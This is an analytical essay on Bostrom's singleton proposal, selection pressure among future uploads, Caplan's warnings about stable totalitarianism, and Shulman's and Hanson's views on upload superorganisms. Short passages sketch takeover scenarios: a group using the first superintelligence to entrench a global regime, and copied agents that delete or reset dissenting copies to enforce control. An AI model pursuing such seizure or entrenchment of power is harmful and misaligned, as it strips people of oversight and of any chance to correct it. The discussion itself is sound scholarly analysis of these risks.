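People could try to prevent fitness-maximisers from ever appearing. Bostrom thinks that an advanced civilisation could eliminate accidental mutations. It could check each copy of an upload against the original before running it, and encrypt its self-copying machines so that almost any random change would destroy them. But agents also change as they grow up, learn, adopt new ideas and add new abilities, and modules from different minds may behave unpredictably when combined. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban experiments and self-improvement and freeze its organisation. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and finds it undesirable in itself.

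In a footnote, he suggests a less drastic safeguard, which he calls a safety pact. Before you alter your own mind, you give people you trust the power to undo the change if they judge that your earlier self would have rejected it. An upload could give this power to a copy of itself.

A pact helps only people who want to stay as they are, and some don't. In the 2004 mailing-list discussion, Sebastian Hagen wrote that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he would do after uploading. Bostrom assumed that such people already existed. Even if no new fitness-maximisers appeared, those already alive would multiply until they dominated, and he saw no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He therefore gave prevention only a supporting role, in cases where the harm is specific and the remedy imposes little burden, such as a law against building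 powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

### Changing what pays

The other remedy accepts that fitness-maximisers will exist and tries to remove their advantage. Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would mean helping the weak, because a society's laws and customs already help determine which types count as strong, and the society can change them.

Eudaemonic agents need only some niche where their way of life is also the fittest. Many other agents would be harmless, and some would be very useful, as other species are to us. Bostrom mentions unconscious robots that own property. These robots might reduce eudaemonic agents' share of the world's resources but still leave those agents with more in total, by making everyone richer.

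Bostrom would rather a government tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds than ban outsourcing. He expects a ban to be expensive, because outsourcing would be the best way to do many tasks. Under a tax, outsourcing would continue where it brings the largest gains, and the government could set the rate high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

Bostrom gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the mechanism works. Fitness-maximisers and eudaemonic agents start with equal wealth, which grows by 3% a year for the fitness-maximisers and 2% for the eudaemonic agents. Each year, the government takes 0.5% of the fitness-maximisers' capital and gives it to the eudaemonic agents. Both groups' wealth then grows by 2.5% a year (3 − 0.5 and 2 + 0.5), so they stay equal.

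The levy also corrects small errors. If *F* is the fitness-maximisers' wealth and *E* the eudaemonic agents', the second type grows each year by

2% + 0.5% × (*F*/*E*)

If the fitness-maximisers became twice as rich as the eudaemonic agents, the same levy would raise the eudaemonic agents' growth to 3%, and they would catch up. If the fitness-maximisers were only half as rich, the eudaemonic agents' growth would fall to 2.25%, and their lead would shrink. Either way, the two types would return to equal wealth without the government having to adjust the rate.

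All this assumes the tax office can tell the two types apart. A fitness-maximiser who could pass as eudaemonic would escape the levy and collect the subsidy. Selection would then favour agents that pass the test, whether or not they are eudaemonic. If the test were hours spent on music, which would be easier to test for than consciousness, the population might fill up with agents who play music all day and feel nothing.

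In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson raises a related doubt. He accepts that there may be an equilibrium in which the agents who reproduce most also happen to serve some other set of values. But he thinks the conditions for it may be hard to sustain over long periods, and that the equilibrium might drift towards supporting different values. A government that relied on Bostrom's method would have to keep checking that it was still subsidising the right thing.

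### Why he did not trust the market

One might expect people who value a eudaemonic life to pay for it themselves. Governments today see no special need to tax investment so that people will spend more on enjoying themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons why free choice might not be enough here:

- Property may not be safe. Fitness-maximisers who became very powerful could take what the others own, either openly or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Theft could go both ways, but he expects the less productive side to lose more. And nobody yet owns most of the universe.
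- Values may leak away. Now and then, a eudaemonic agent or one of its children will turn into a fitness-maximiser. Unless at least as many change in the other direction, the eudaemonic population will dwindle even if nobody robs it.
- Everyone may leave the cost to others. Suppose a million people would like there to be eudaemonic agents in the distant future. Each of them knows that one contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the agents die out although all million would have preferred to pay for a conservation fund.

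The problem of unpaid contributions is less serious for the near future than it looks. People who enjoy music pay for it for their own sake, which incidentally keeps musicians in business, so no fund is necessary. The problem applies fully only to a future that none of the contributors will see. The worries about theft and changing values don't depend on anyone's generosity, and they also grow more serious over longer periods. All three problems are reasons to expect markets to fall short, but they don't show that a government would do better, since a government can also be robbed, captured or gradually change its values.

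### From one society to the whole world

Any state could try the levy within its own borders, but Bostrom argues that it would eventually fail because selection would continue between states. States that put everything into growth would outperform those that spent some of their income on protecting eudaemonic life. In the long run, the protective states would become insignificant, die out or abandon the policy.

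The invented example can show how long this might take. Suppose that a rival society outside the levy's reach starts with 1% of the taxed society's wealth. It consists entirely of fitness-maximisers and grows by 3% a year, while the taxed society grows by 2.5%. The rival catches up after *t* years, where

0.01 × (1.03/1.025)^*t* = 1

This gives *t* = ln 100 / ln(1.03/1.025), or about 946 years. After another 946 years, the rival is 100 times as rich as the taxed society. The table shows the eudaemonic agents' share of the two societies' combined wealth under three policies.

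| Year | No levy | Levy in one society | Levy in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 473 | 1% | 45% | 50% |
| 946 | 0.01% | 25% | 50% |
| 1,892 | under 0.00001% | 0.5% | 50% |

Without the levy, the small rival would never exceed about 2% of the larger society's wealth, because both would soon consist almost entirely of fitness-maximisers. By protecting eudaemonic agents from competition within their society, the levy makes the whole society vulnerable to competition from other societies.

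But the local policy still helps considerably. After 946 years, it leaves the eudaemonic agents with a quarter of all wealth instead of a ten-thousandth. Their wealth also grows by 2.5% a year, so they become poorer only relative to the rival. The taxed society would also have nine centuries to persuade the rival to adopt the levy, which is plenty of time.

Bostrom has two replies to this. First, the long run could be quite short for uploads. If the percentages in the example applied to weeks instead of years, the rival would catch up in 18 years. Second, a state that expects to fall behind may cut its support for eudaemonic life long before any rival overtakes it, so the damage could begin almost immediately.

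Bostrom allows one exception, for policies that also maximize a society's productivity. A state might find that workers with time for friendship and music invent more. It could then protect those things on its own, without a singleton. But the premise that valued traits no longer help rules this out.

A singleton could keep the levy going because it would have no outside competitors. It would still have to manage internal competition so that no group grew strong enough to overturn its constitution. Bostrom suggests doing this with separate tax codes for the two types and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous agents. Assadi later argued in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that firm agreements between independent powers, or technology that strongly favours defence, might also stop competition.

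The argument supports the claim that only a singleton *could* protect these traits, which is much weaker than the claim that a singleton *would* protect them. In a mailing-list message of November 1998, Bostrom had associated a singleton with global efficiency but did not specify what goal that efficiency would serve. A singleton devoted to maximum output could impose constant work and no play everywhere, leaving no society free to choose differently.

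### A costly route through war

Eudaemonic agents might also survive without anyone planning it. Bostrom imagines a general war over resources in which intelligent agents, unlike weeds crowding out a slower plant, can form alliances. Each side would probably include both eudaemonic agents and their more efficient competitors, so the eudaemonic agents might not die out as one would expect on ecological grounds.

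Alliances today shift with circumstances, so a weak member can never be sure that the strong ones won't turn on it after the victory. Bostrom supposes that advanced agents could scan each other's minds and control their own motives, and so permanently bind themselves to an alliance in a way others could verify. When war broke out, rival coalitions would compete for uncommitted agents. Some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the winning coalition, and they would remain safe because its members could never change their allegiance.

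Their terms would depend on what they could offer. They could bargain well if the coalitions were evenly matched and needed every recruit, but in a one-sided war the stronger coalition might not bother to bargain. The war would also kill people and destroy wealth, and Bostrom notes that someone might use a weapon that kills everyone. A permanent alliance strong enough to enforce its laws on the whole world is itself a kind of singleton, so he concludes that it would be better to set one up directly, without a war.

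Bostrom suggests that a singleton could come about through international agreements, better surveillance and lie detection, and disasters that show people the dangers of a divided world. He also points to a long historical trend towards political integration on ever larger scales, and says that its logical end would be a singleton. The trend is real, but the final step would differ from all the earlier ones because a union of the whole world would have no outside enemies, which gave many earlier unions a reason to form.

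### Keeping control across space

A singleton that settled other stars would have to enforce its laws over distances that a message takes years to cross. Bostrom treats this as a technical problem and outlines a solution in a footnote. The singleton would build into every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. These laws would require colonists to give all their offspring the same desire, and to tighten checks on reproduction as technology improved so that the chance of a defector would approach zero. The singleton could put off large-scale colonisation until it had mastered these methods.

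A chance that approaches zero may not be low enough, because the number of colonists would be rising at the same time. If generation *n* contains *N*ₙ colonists, and each has a chance *p*ₙ of defecting, the expected number of defectors over all generations is

*N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + *N*₃*p*₃ + …

If each of a trillion colonists has a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting, the singleton should expect a thousand defectors. The expected number will stay below one only if the risk per colonist falls faster than the population grows. Most defectors deep inside settled territory could probably do little harm, because loyal colonists would surround them. But a defector at the edge could start the race that Hanson modelled, and Hanson thought enforcers would struggle to catch anyone who had got ahead of the wave of colonization.

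The proposal also depends on preventing unwanted variants, the same method that Bostrom had called a non-starter for protecting eudaemonic agents at home. He can partly defend the difference, because at home the method would have to control everything about a person that might make them more competitive, while in space it would have to fix only one desire and could leave the rest free to change. But he had also warned that learning and new abilities can change a mind unpredictably, and he does not explain why they would not change this desire.

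### How likely the danger is, and the risk of the cure

This argument depends on whether the valued traits would stop helping their bearers compete, and Bostrom offers no evidence that they would. His two scenarios show only that this is possible. He was less neutral in 2002, when *Existential Risks* listed the gradual erosion of human values by evolution among the dangers with a significant probability.

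Others doubted that selection would affect very advanced minds at all. In January 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued on a mailing list that selection requires not only limited resources but also frequent deaths to free them. Perry Metzger answered that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and evolve anyway. Metzger is right as long as there is room to grow, because a faster-growing type can then gain share without anyone dying. But once all resources are owned and no owner dies or sells, a newcomer has no resources to grow with. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest in a world with secure property, which is also where Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents have the best chance of avoiding extinction.

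At the end of the 2004 essay, Bostrom warns that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, such as the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. He therefore treats the question of which policies people should support now as separate. Suppose that permanent oppression would be as bad as losing what people value to unrestrained competition, and that a singleton that avoided oppression would always prevent that loss. Creating a singleton would then make sense only if the chance of it becoming permanently oppressive were lower than the chance of unrestrained competition destroying what people value. Bostrom does not estimate either probability.

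People could wait until they know more about *p*, but waiting is also risky. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that such an evolutionary process, or a race into space, may be impossible to stop once it has begun, and that the only workable policy may be to prevent it from starting. A singleton formed too late might be unable to catch the fastest colonists.

The same survey lists two kinds of bad world government as existential risks. In one, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and permanently ends technological progress. In the other, an intolerant regime allows only a small part of the good that an advanced civilisation could achieve. A small group might create such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligent machine and could choose its goals. Bostrom thought advanced surveillance or mind control could protect a misguided world government against revolt.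 Two years later, he listed advances in surveillance among the things that could help a singleton form.

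## 2005 to 2008: how a single authority could destroy diversity and block correction

Bostrom's 2004 essay gave the dangers of a singleton only a few lines. A year later, he discussed them alongside the benefits in *What is a Singleton?*. He argued that a singleton could prevent arms races and races to colonise space, reshape the fitness function, and stop whoever first gained a decisive technology from taking everything. But he also warned that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

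### What neighbours do for a badly run state

Bostrom names five processes that limit the damage when one of many states stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, but none of them would work in a bad singleton.

- Other states may overtake it. As it loses wealth and influence to them, its mistakes affect a smaller part of the world.
- Other states may invade or intervene, as the Allies did against Nazi Germany.
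- Some of its people may leave. They escape, and the threat of losing more workers and taxpayers gives the rulers a reason to treat the rest better. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects to world government partly because nobody could "vote with their feet" against it.
- Knowledge may reach it from outside. A state that invents nothing can still import vaccines and better crops.
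- More successful societies may inspire reform or revolution, because they prove that people can live better.

Bostrom had feared that a state that taxed growth to protect friendship and music would also be overtaken. Rivals gain on any state that grows slowly, whether it starves its people or gives them free afternoons. Emigration and the example of other states are more selective because they depend on what people want. People flee famine and secret police, but few would leave a country because it protected friendship and music. Migrants also follow high wages, so emigration still puts some pressure on states to grow. Ideally, a central authority would stop the race for growth while preserving free movement and visible alternatives.

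### Caplan on why tyrannies ended

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a darker version of the same argument. He previewed it on the blog Econlib (2005) and published it as *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan calls governments "totalitarian" if they try to remake human nature, which requires suppressing every competing set of values. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China killed about 110 million civilians in total. None of the three stayed totalitarian for very long, and Caplan asked whether that was inherent in such regimes or an accident.

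Caplan thinks the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war, which a less aggressive foreign policy would have avoided. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then chose to soften the regimes. Khrushchev freed most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers. Gorbachev's moderate reforms of the 1980s escaped his control and ended the Soviet system. In China, Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands. The regimes were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan rejects the common view that these systems changed because they didn't work.

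In Caplan's account, later leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. Senior officials had the most contact with the outside world. A regime can shut this knowledge out, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it also stops learning from abroad, and eventually its neighbours may be able to remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian state with free neighbours must therefore either expose its future leaders to doubt or fall behind.

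A world regime would escape this choice. Its officials would have no better society to look at, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Caplan thinks stagnation would make the regime more secure, because a ruler who avoids all change doesn't have to work out which changes are dangerous. New technology might also help the regime stay in power, for instance by revealing which officials have private doubts.

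A few totalitarian states could be almost as stable as one. Caplan takes this case from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three equally miserable empires divide the world. An official who travelled from one to another would see nothing to envy. Independent states therefore help correct each other only if at least one of them is noticeably better.

The evidence for all this is thin, as Caplan admits. He counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation because the events were so interconnected. His explanation also fits Gorbachev better than Khrushchev, who may have stopped most of the killing partly because he and his colleagues were tired of living in fear. Officials of a world regime could have the same motive, and their leaders would still die. A more hopeful LessWrong post looks at history and concludes that dictatorships don't seem very stable and that regimes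 rarely take a severe turn for the worse after their first few generations of leaders, but it calls this a very informal picture.

A world despot would also lack foreign enemies. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's preview at Econlib, argued that this would remove the usual excuse for extraordinary powers. Caplan repeats Orwell's remark that hostile regimes support one another by keeping their followers fervent. A world regime might have to invent an enemy or manage without that fervour among its followers.

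### What Caplan's probabilities imply

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, both overall and under particular conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
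| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The figures in the last two rows differ by a factor of 250, but much of that gap is a matter of definition, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist while the number of independent countries holds steady. The 25% is more informative. Caplan was arguing against world government, yet he gave a united world a three-in-four chance of avoiding a thousand-year tyranny.

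We can also work out how likely he must have thought unification was. Let *u* be the chance that the number of countries falls to one, and suppose that every other case is as safe as his 0.1%. Then

0.25*u* + 0.001(1 − *u*) = 0.05

which gives *u* of about 20%. If a world of three or four large states is more dangerous than 0.1%, as Orwell's example suggests, *u* must be lower.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. Caplan's 5% estimate is for a different event, since it covers any regime that lasts a thousand years. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

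Caplan reports in a footnote that Bostrom disputed part of the argument in correspondence. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present division into states does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was that it would later decay, with no free country left outside it. Bostrom also thought that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. If he is wrong, and one country could conquer the world with a new technology, staying divided would not keep the risk anywhere near 0.1%, and a singleton that people set up deliberately might be safer.

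Caplan's warning about motives also applies to Bostrom's proposal. Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave danger. He had environmentalism in mind, but a campaign to protect love and art from selection pressure would also fit this description.

### How protection could narrow what it protects

The regimes Caplan describes aim to suppress variety. A well-meaning central authority could also reduce it, just by carrying out the plan Bostrom described in 2004.

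Officials must decide which traits count as valuable before they can tax fitness-maximisers and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Some cases would be hard even for honest officials. An upload who rents a language module to put her thoughts into words might be losing part of herself, or she might be exploring a new kind of friendship between minds. A narrow definition will exclude ways of living that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it, while a broad one will make it easier for fitness-maximisers to qualify. Officials can't solve this problem with more study, because the new ways of living don't exist yet.

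In discussing genetic engineering, Caplan argues that parents who chose their children's genes would want different things, so their children would differ too, while a government would be tempted to breed conformity. He may be too optimistic about how much parents' choices would differ, since he expects them all to want healthier, smarter and better-looking children, and parents who worried about their children's prospects might copy whatever choices led to good jobs. But if parents made the decisions, no single mistake about human nature would affect every child.

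Dissent is also a problem for a singleton that protects eudaemonic life, because the singleton has to stop any group from growing strong enough to overturn its constitution. Suppose an economist discovers that half of the subsidised musicians feel nothing, and she campaigns to end the subsidy. A fitness-maximiser who wanted to pay less tax would campaign for the same thing and might well quote her research. The authority has good reason to suspect such campaigns, since Bostrom feared that fitness-maximisers would persuade governments to change the law in their favour. But if it silences the economist, it will keep subsidising musicians who feel nothing.

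Caplan describes how people in totalitarian states were afraid to pass on bad news because a warning sounded like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A liberal singleton could let people argue for any change and punish only force or fraud. Because no one could overthrow it, it could safely be more tolerant than an insecure dictator, but it would also face fewer consequences for intolerance. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson points out that governments become freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves as outside competition weakens.

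Subsidies add a bias of their own, because they go to whatever the authority already recognises. Take the earlier example of a levy, in which fitness-maximisers and recognised eudaemonic agents both end up growing by 2.5% a year. Now a small group develops a new way of life that is worth just as much as the recognised ones and would grow by 2% a year if left alone. The tax office mistakes its members for fitness-maximisers and takes 0.5% of their capital, so they grow by only 1.5%. After *t* years, their wealth relative to that of the recognised agents has changed by a factor of

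(1.015/1.025)^*t*

This is about 0.38 after a century and 0.01 after 470 years. The levy makes the newcomers fall behind both the fitness-maximisers and other eudaemonic agents. Without any levy, they would have kept pace with other eudaemonic agents and lost ground to the fitness-maximisers at almost exactly this rate. If the tax office left them alone, they would still fall behind at about half that rate.

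The authority could set money aside for experiments, but its officials would then choose which ones to fund. Mill expected valuable new customs to come from a few eccentrics whom most people disapprove of, and committees rarely fund such people.

### Ten societies or one

Arithmetic alone doesn't settle much about the warning against putting all the eggs in one basket. Suppose that ten equally large, independent societies each have a 30% chance of going bad, and that a single world authority has the same chance.

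| | Ten independent societies | One authority |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the world that is bad | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that none of it is bad | 2.8% | 70% |
| Chance that all of it is bad | 0.0006% | 30% |

The chance that all ten societies go bad is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, but the chance that at least one does is over 97%. Someone who cares only about the average outcome has no reason to prefer either arrangement, and someone who wants above all to avoid even one oppressed society should prefer the single authority. The case for ten societies therefore needs another premise, and there are at least three candidates.

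One is recovery. Suppose a bad society with good neighbours has a 20% chance of reforming in each century, because its people can flee and its leaders can compare. A bad world authority has no neighbours, so its chance is only 2%. If good societies stay good, the expected bad share after five centuries is

- 0.3 × 0.8^5, or about 10%, with ten societies
- 0.3 × 0.98^5, or about 27%, with one authority

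To do as well as the ten societies, the authority would have to start with a risk of about 11% instead of 30%. These rates are invented, and they depend on Caplan's claim that regimes reform largely because of outside comparison. If regimes soften mostly because rulers die and their successors want a quieter life, the two rates would be closer and the ten societies' advantage would shrink.

Societies can also correct their mistakes by imitating each other. Caplan argues that when different policies exist side by side, people can more easily see which of them work. Suppose the quality of a society's policies is a random score between 0 and 100. A single authority would score 50 on average, while the best of ten societies would average about 91. If the other nine copy the best, the whole world gains. However, they may instead copy whichever society grows fastest, which would spread the traits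 that Bostrom feared. Copying also makes societies more alike, so they are more likely to fail together.

The last candidate is an aversion to total loss. If a world that has gone entirely bad is more than ten times as terrible as a world where a tenth has, then ten societies are safer than one, even if the average loss is the same. One reason to think so is that the survivors of a partial disaster can rebuild. 80,000 Hours quotes a similar distinction from the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances for a good future. If those chances return when the regime falls, he calls it a dark age. On this view, much of the aversion to total loss is a concern about whether humanity can recover.

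The example depends more on the societies' risks being independent than on the 30% figure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some shared cause, such as a popular ideology, ruins all ten societies at once, and that otherwise each society has an independent risk of about 22%. Each society's total risk is still about 30%, but the chance that all ten go bad is now about one in ten, instead of 6 in a million.

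Bostrom could argue this point strongly, because selection pressure is itself a shared cause, and he thought no society could resist it alone. Having ten separate societies protects well against misrule, which tends to begin in one place, but it does little against a danger that comes from those societies competing with each other.

### Bostrom's reply: variety inside the singleton

In the 2005 note, Bostrom answers part of the objection by arguing that people should not assume a singleton would have the faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a habit of expanding their own powers. It could be as minimal as his barely visible machine. That machine might even use evolutionary algorithms, which generate and test many variants, to increase diversity if that served its goals. A good singleton might also maintain different societies within itself, and this "internal ecology" would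 reduce the risk of global failure.

A minimal singleton would endanger variety less, but it might protect values less too. An authority that only keeps the peace would not stop fitness-maximisers from peacefully outgrowing everyone else. To stop them, it would need at least a levy, a definition of who pays it, and officials who can inspect minds or accounts. It would need broader powers to protect particular values more precisely.

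*World Government* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys a similar debate among political philosophers. Michael Walzer doubted that a global state could accommodate today's range of cultures, because most orthodox religions and some other groups need a degree of separation to pass on their way of life. Alexander Wendt thought that a world state would need common control over organised violence but could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone. Nancy Kokaz went further in 2005 and argued that local communities need a global state to protect them from being homogenised by global capitalism. Her argument is close to Bostrom's, but the threat she describes is present-day markets rather than future uploads.

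An internal ecology could restore most of the five corrective processes, but only for mistakes below the top.

| Process | If one member society goes bad | If the central authority goes bad |
|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | Other members may outgrow it, if the centre lets them | No rival exists |
| Intervention | The centre can step in | No outsider can |
| Emigration | People can move to another member | They have nowhere to go |
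| Imported knowledge | Members can learn from each other | The centre can learn from members, if it listens |
| Example | Better members inspire reform | A good member can embarrass the centre, which may abolish it |

In some ways, the members of a good singleton would be safer than today's states. The centre could guarantee everyone the right to leave a bad society and require other societies to admit those who leave, which no authority does now. Its officials could also learn a great deal from the member societies. If they sincerely want to know which ways of living are good, they can learn as much from a province they have the power to abolish as from an independent country.

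The problem arises when the central authority doesn't want to learn. Caplan's officials lost faith because they could see flourishing countries that their own government had no power to shut down. A ruler with power over the flourishing society could end the comparison by shutting that society down, and would be more tempted to do so the more damaging the comparison was.

Political scientists have studied what might restrain a central government in this position. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, argue that a federal constitution lasts only if officials at every level have an incentive to obey it. In their model, the centre can extract more from its members when leaving is more costly. A simple version shows why. Suppose a member society gains 100 from belonging to the federation and could earn 60 outside it, but leaving costs *c*. If the centre takes *x*,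 the member will stay as long as

100 − *x* ≥ 60 − *c*

The centre can therefore take up to 40 + *c*, which is 40 if leaving is free and 70 if leaving costs 30. Under a singleton nobody can leave, so this limit disappears. De Figueiredo and Weingast also found that the centre keeps more for itself when it founded the federation than when independent states did. An internal ecology that a singleton sets up for its own purposes would resemble a federation founded by the centre, which is the less favourable case for the members.

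According to *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007), a centre that is too strong may overawe its members, but weakening it too much lets them free-ride until the federation falls apart. In Bostrom's case, free-riding would mean that a member quietly stops collecting the levy and grows faster than the others. A centre that couldn't prevent this would fail at the task it was created to do.

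Governments do take back autonomy they have granted. Germann and Sambanis's *Lost Autonomy* dataset records every major loss of autonomy among more than 750 ethnic groups between 1800 and 2012. Their paper *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (2021) reports that groups that had lost autonomy were more likely to make separatist claims, and that these claims were more likely to turn violent if the loss was recent. A later analysis, *Restrictions of Ethnic Group Rights and the Violent Escalation of Self-Determination Conflicts*, covers every self-determination dispute from 1945 to 2020 and also finds that such losses raise the risk of violence.

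These findings suggest that revoking autonomy can seriously harm a government, though they don't show how often autonomy survives. A prudent government will take the danger of revolt into account. A singleton would have much less to fear from revolt because it can, by definition, defeat any internal threat.

Variety that depends on a central authority's permission may also shrink before that permission is revoked. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power to interfere with them, even if that person leaves them alone. A member society under such power has a practical reason to avoid experiments it knows the centre dislikes. If it avoids them, the centre will never find out whether they would have worked.

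The singleton could make its members' autonomy harder to revoke by dividing its power. Wendt's world state would not need to abolish national armies, and members who kept theirs might be able to defend one another's autonomy against the centre. If they could do so reliably, the members would jointly replace the officials at the centre as the highest authority, and a majority of them could still act against the society whose way of life they liked least.

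## 2009 to 2013: whether good values could survive competition without a central authority

Giving one authority permanent power over everyone makes sense only if competition would otherwise destroy what people value, and Bostrom had left open whether it would. Between 2009 and 2013, several writers asked whether agents with good values could keep them while competing as hard as anyone else. If so, love and art might survive without a central authority, and the independent societies that Caplan wanted to preserve could keep correcting one another.

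### Hanson's dream time

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson described the present as a short break from competition. He took the name from Aboriginal Australian tradition, in which the events of the dreamtime established society's values and laws. He argued that people in this age can act on false beliefs and on values that don't help them multiply, and that these false beliefs can decide the course of history.

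Wealth is one reason, because a rich family can act on strange beliefs and still live long and happily, while a family at subsistence that plants its crops by a false theory may starve. Hanson also thinks people evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and morals in good times, because allies and reputation were the main investments that would last until bad times came. By our ancestors' standards, the whole modern era is a very good time. Skilled professionals also produce stories and music far more powerful than anything people once heard around a campfire, and audiences take many of their ideals from these works.

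Hanson calls the results delusions, but he uses the word for two different things. Paying for medicine that doesn't make anyone healthier, one of his examples, is a mistake by the patient's own standards, but having two children and buying a piano instead of having nine children is a mistake only for someone who wants as many descendants as possible.

Assadi gives another reason why selection may have been weak lately. Technology changes so fast that the institutions best suited to one level of it don't have time to displace the others before the next level arrives. If technological progress slows down, selection can have a stronger effect.

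Hanson expects the break to end because growth can't continue. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Groups such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons already grow much faster than their neighbours. He argues that such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and bring income per person back to near subsistence, "unless strong central controls prevent it". Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for central control, but he is much less worried about what happens without it, because he thinks our poor descendants will be basically happy.

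Hanson also expects our descendants to be more diverse than we are in some ways. Cheap travel and communication are now tying the world's cultures together, but descendants who spread across space and redesign their bodies and minds would split into many local economies and cultures. All would still face pressure to give up whatever doesn't help them compete. Hanson thinks universal coordination would be far harder by then, so a central authority would probably have to form during the dream time or not at all. He imagines future tragedies about people who foresaw the slow, adaptive ages ahead and tried in vain to prevent them.

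### Shulman's superorganisms

Competition might also create a central power without anyone planning it. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that selection among uploads would favour superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

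He describes several advantages of being willing to be deleted:

- Human workers are far more productive when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save an upload at its best moment, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold.
- It could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the most successful as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. These gains would accumulate.
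- It could test a saved upload's loyalty in staged situations, make any number of copies, and delete each one before experience changed its values.

An ordinary upload would try to escape all this, but some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. In a 2009 survey, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, especially if another copy could take up their projects. Even an upload that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about each other, because otherwise one might harm another.

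With wages at subsistence, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid other uploads for the computers they need to stay alive. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon dominate the rest. Superorganisms would also have less to fear from war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would completely destroy an enemy but lead to retaliation that killed 90% of the attackers. Ordinary citizens would face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would replace its lost members on new hardware and regard the loss as routine.

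Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could still make enforceable agreements. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and any member of a team could warn the world of a violation. After an inspection, the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't use what they had learned to plan an attack. Shulman thought superorganisms could build a global singleton by extending such agreements, and would have good reason to, because unrestrained competition also threatened their own values.

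Caplan thought that past tyrannies softened mainly because their officials lost faith. A regime staffed by copied uploads could reset its officials before doubts grew and assign one to watch each resident. Shulman said such a regime could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. The singleton would also come too late to protect any values that disappeared while the superorganisms competed. Shulman therefore suggested selecting and testing the first uploads carefully, so that whatever grew from them would start with benevolent values.

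Hanson was sceptical in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that brains, families and firms share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that agreement becomes harder to achieve at larger scales. Copies that do different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge the copies again. A group that kept returning to one saved mind would lose much of what its members had learned, and so would innovate less. He also thought ordinary property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits. For example, before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its computer.

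This is a good reply to the idea that competition leads naturally to a world-sized superorganism. But contracts need someone to enforce them against a copy that changes its mind, while Shulman's copies would enforce the arrangement on themselves. And even if Hanson is right that superorganisms would stay fairly small, a world of many medium-sized ones would have much less diversity of traits than you would expect from its population.

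### Competing now and spending later

Shulman's superorganisms can take part in ruthless competition without giving up their original aims. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that in the long run this would be true of any agent that plans far enough ahead.

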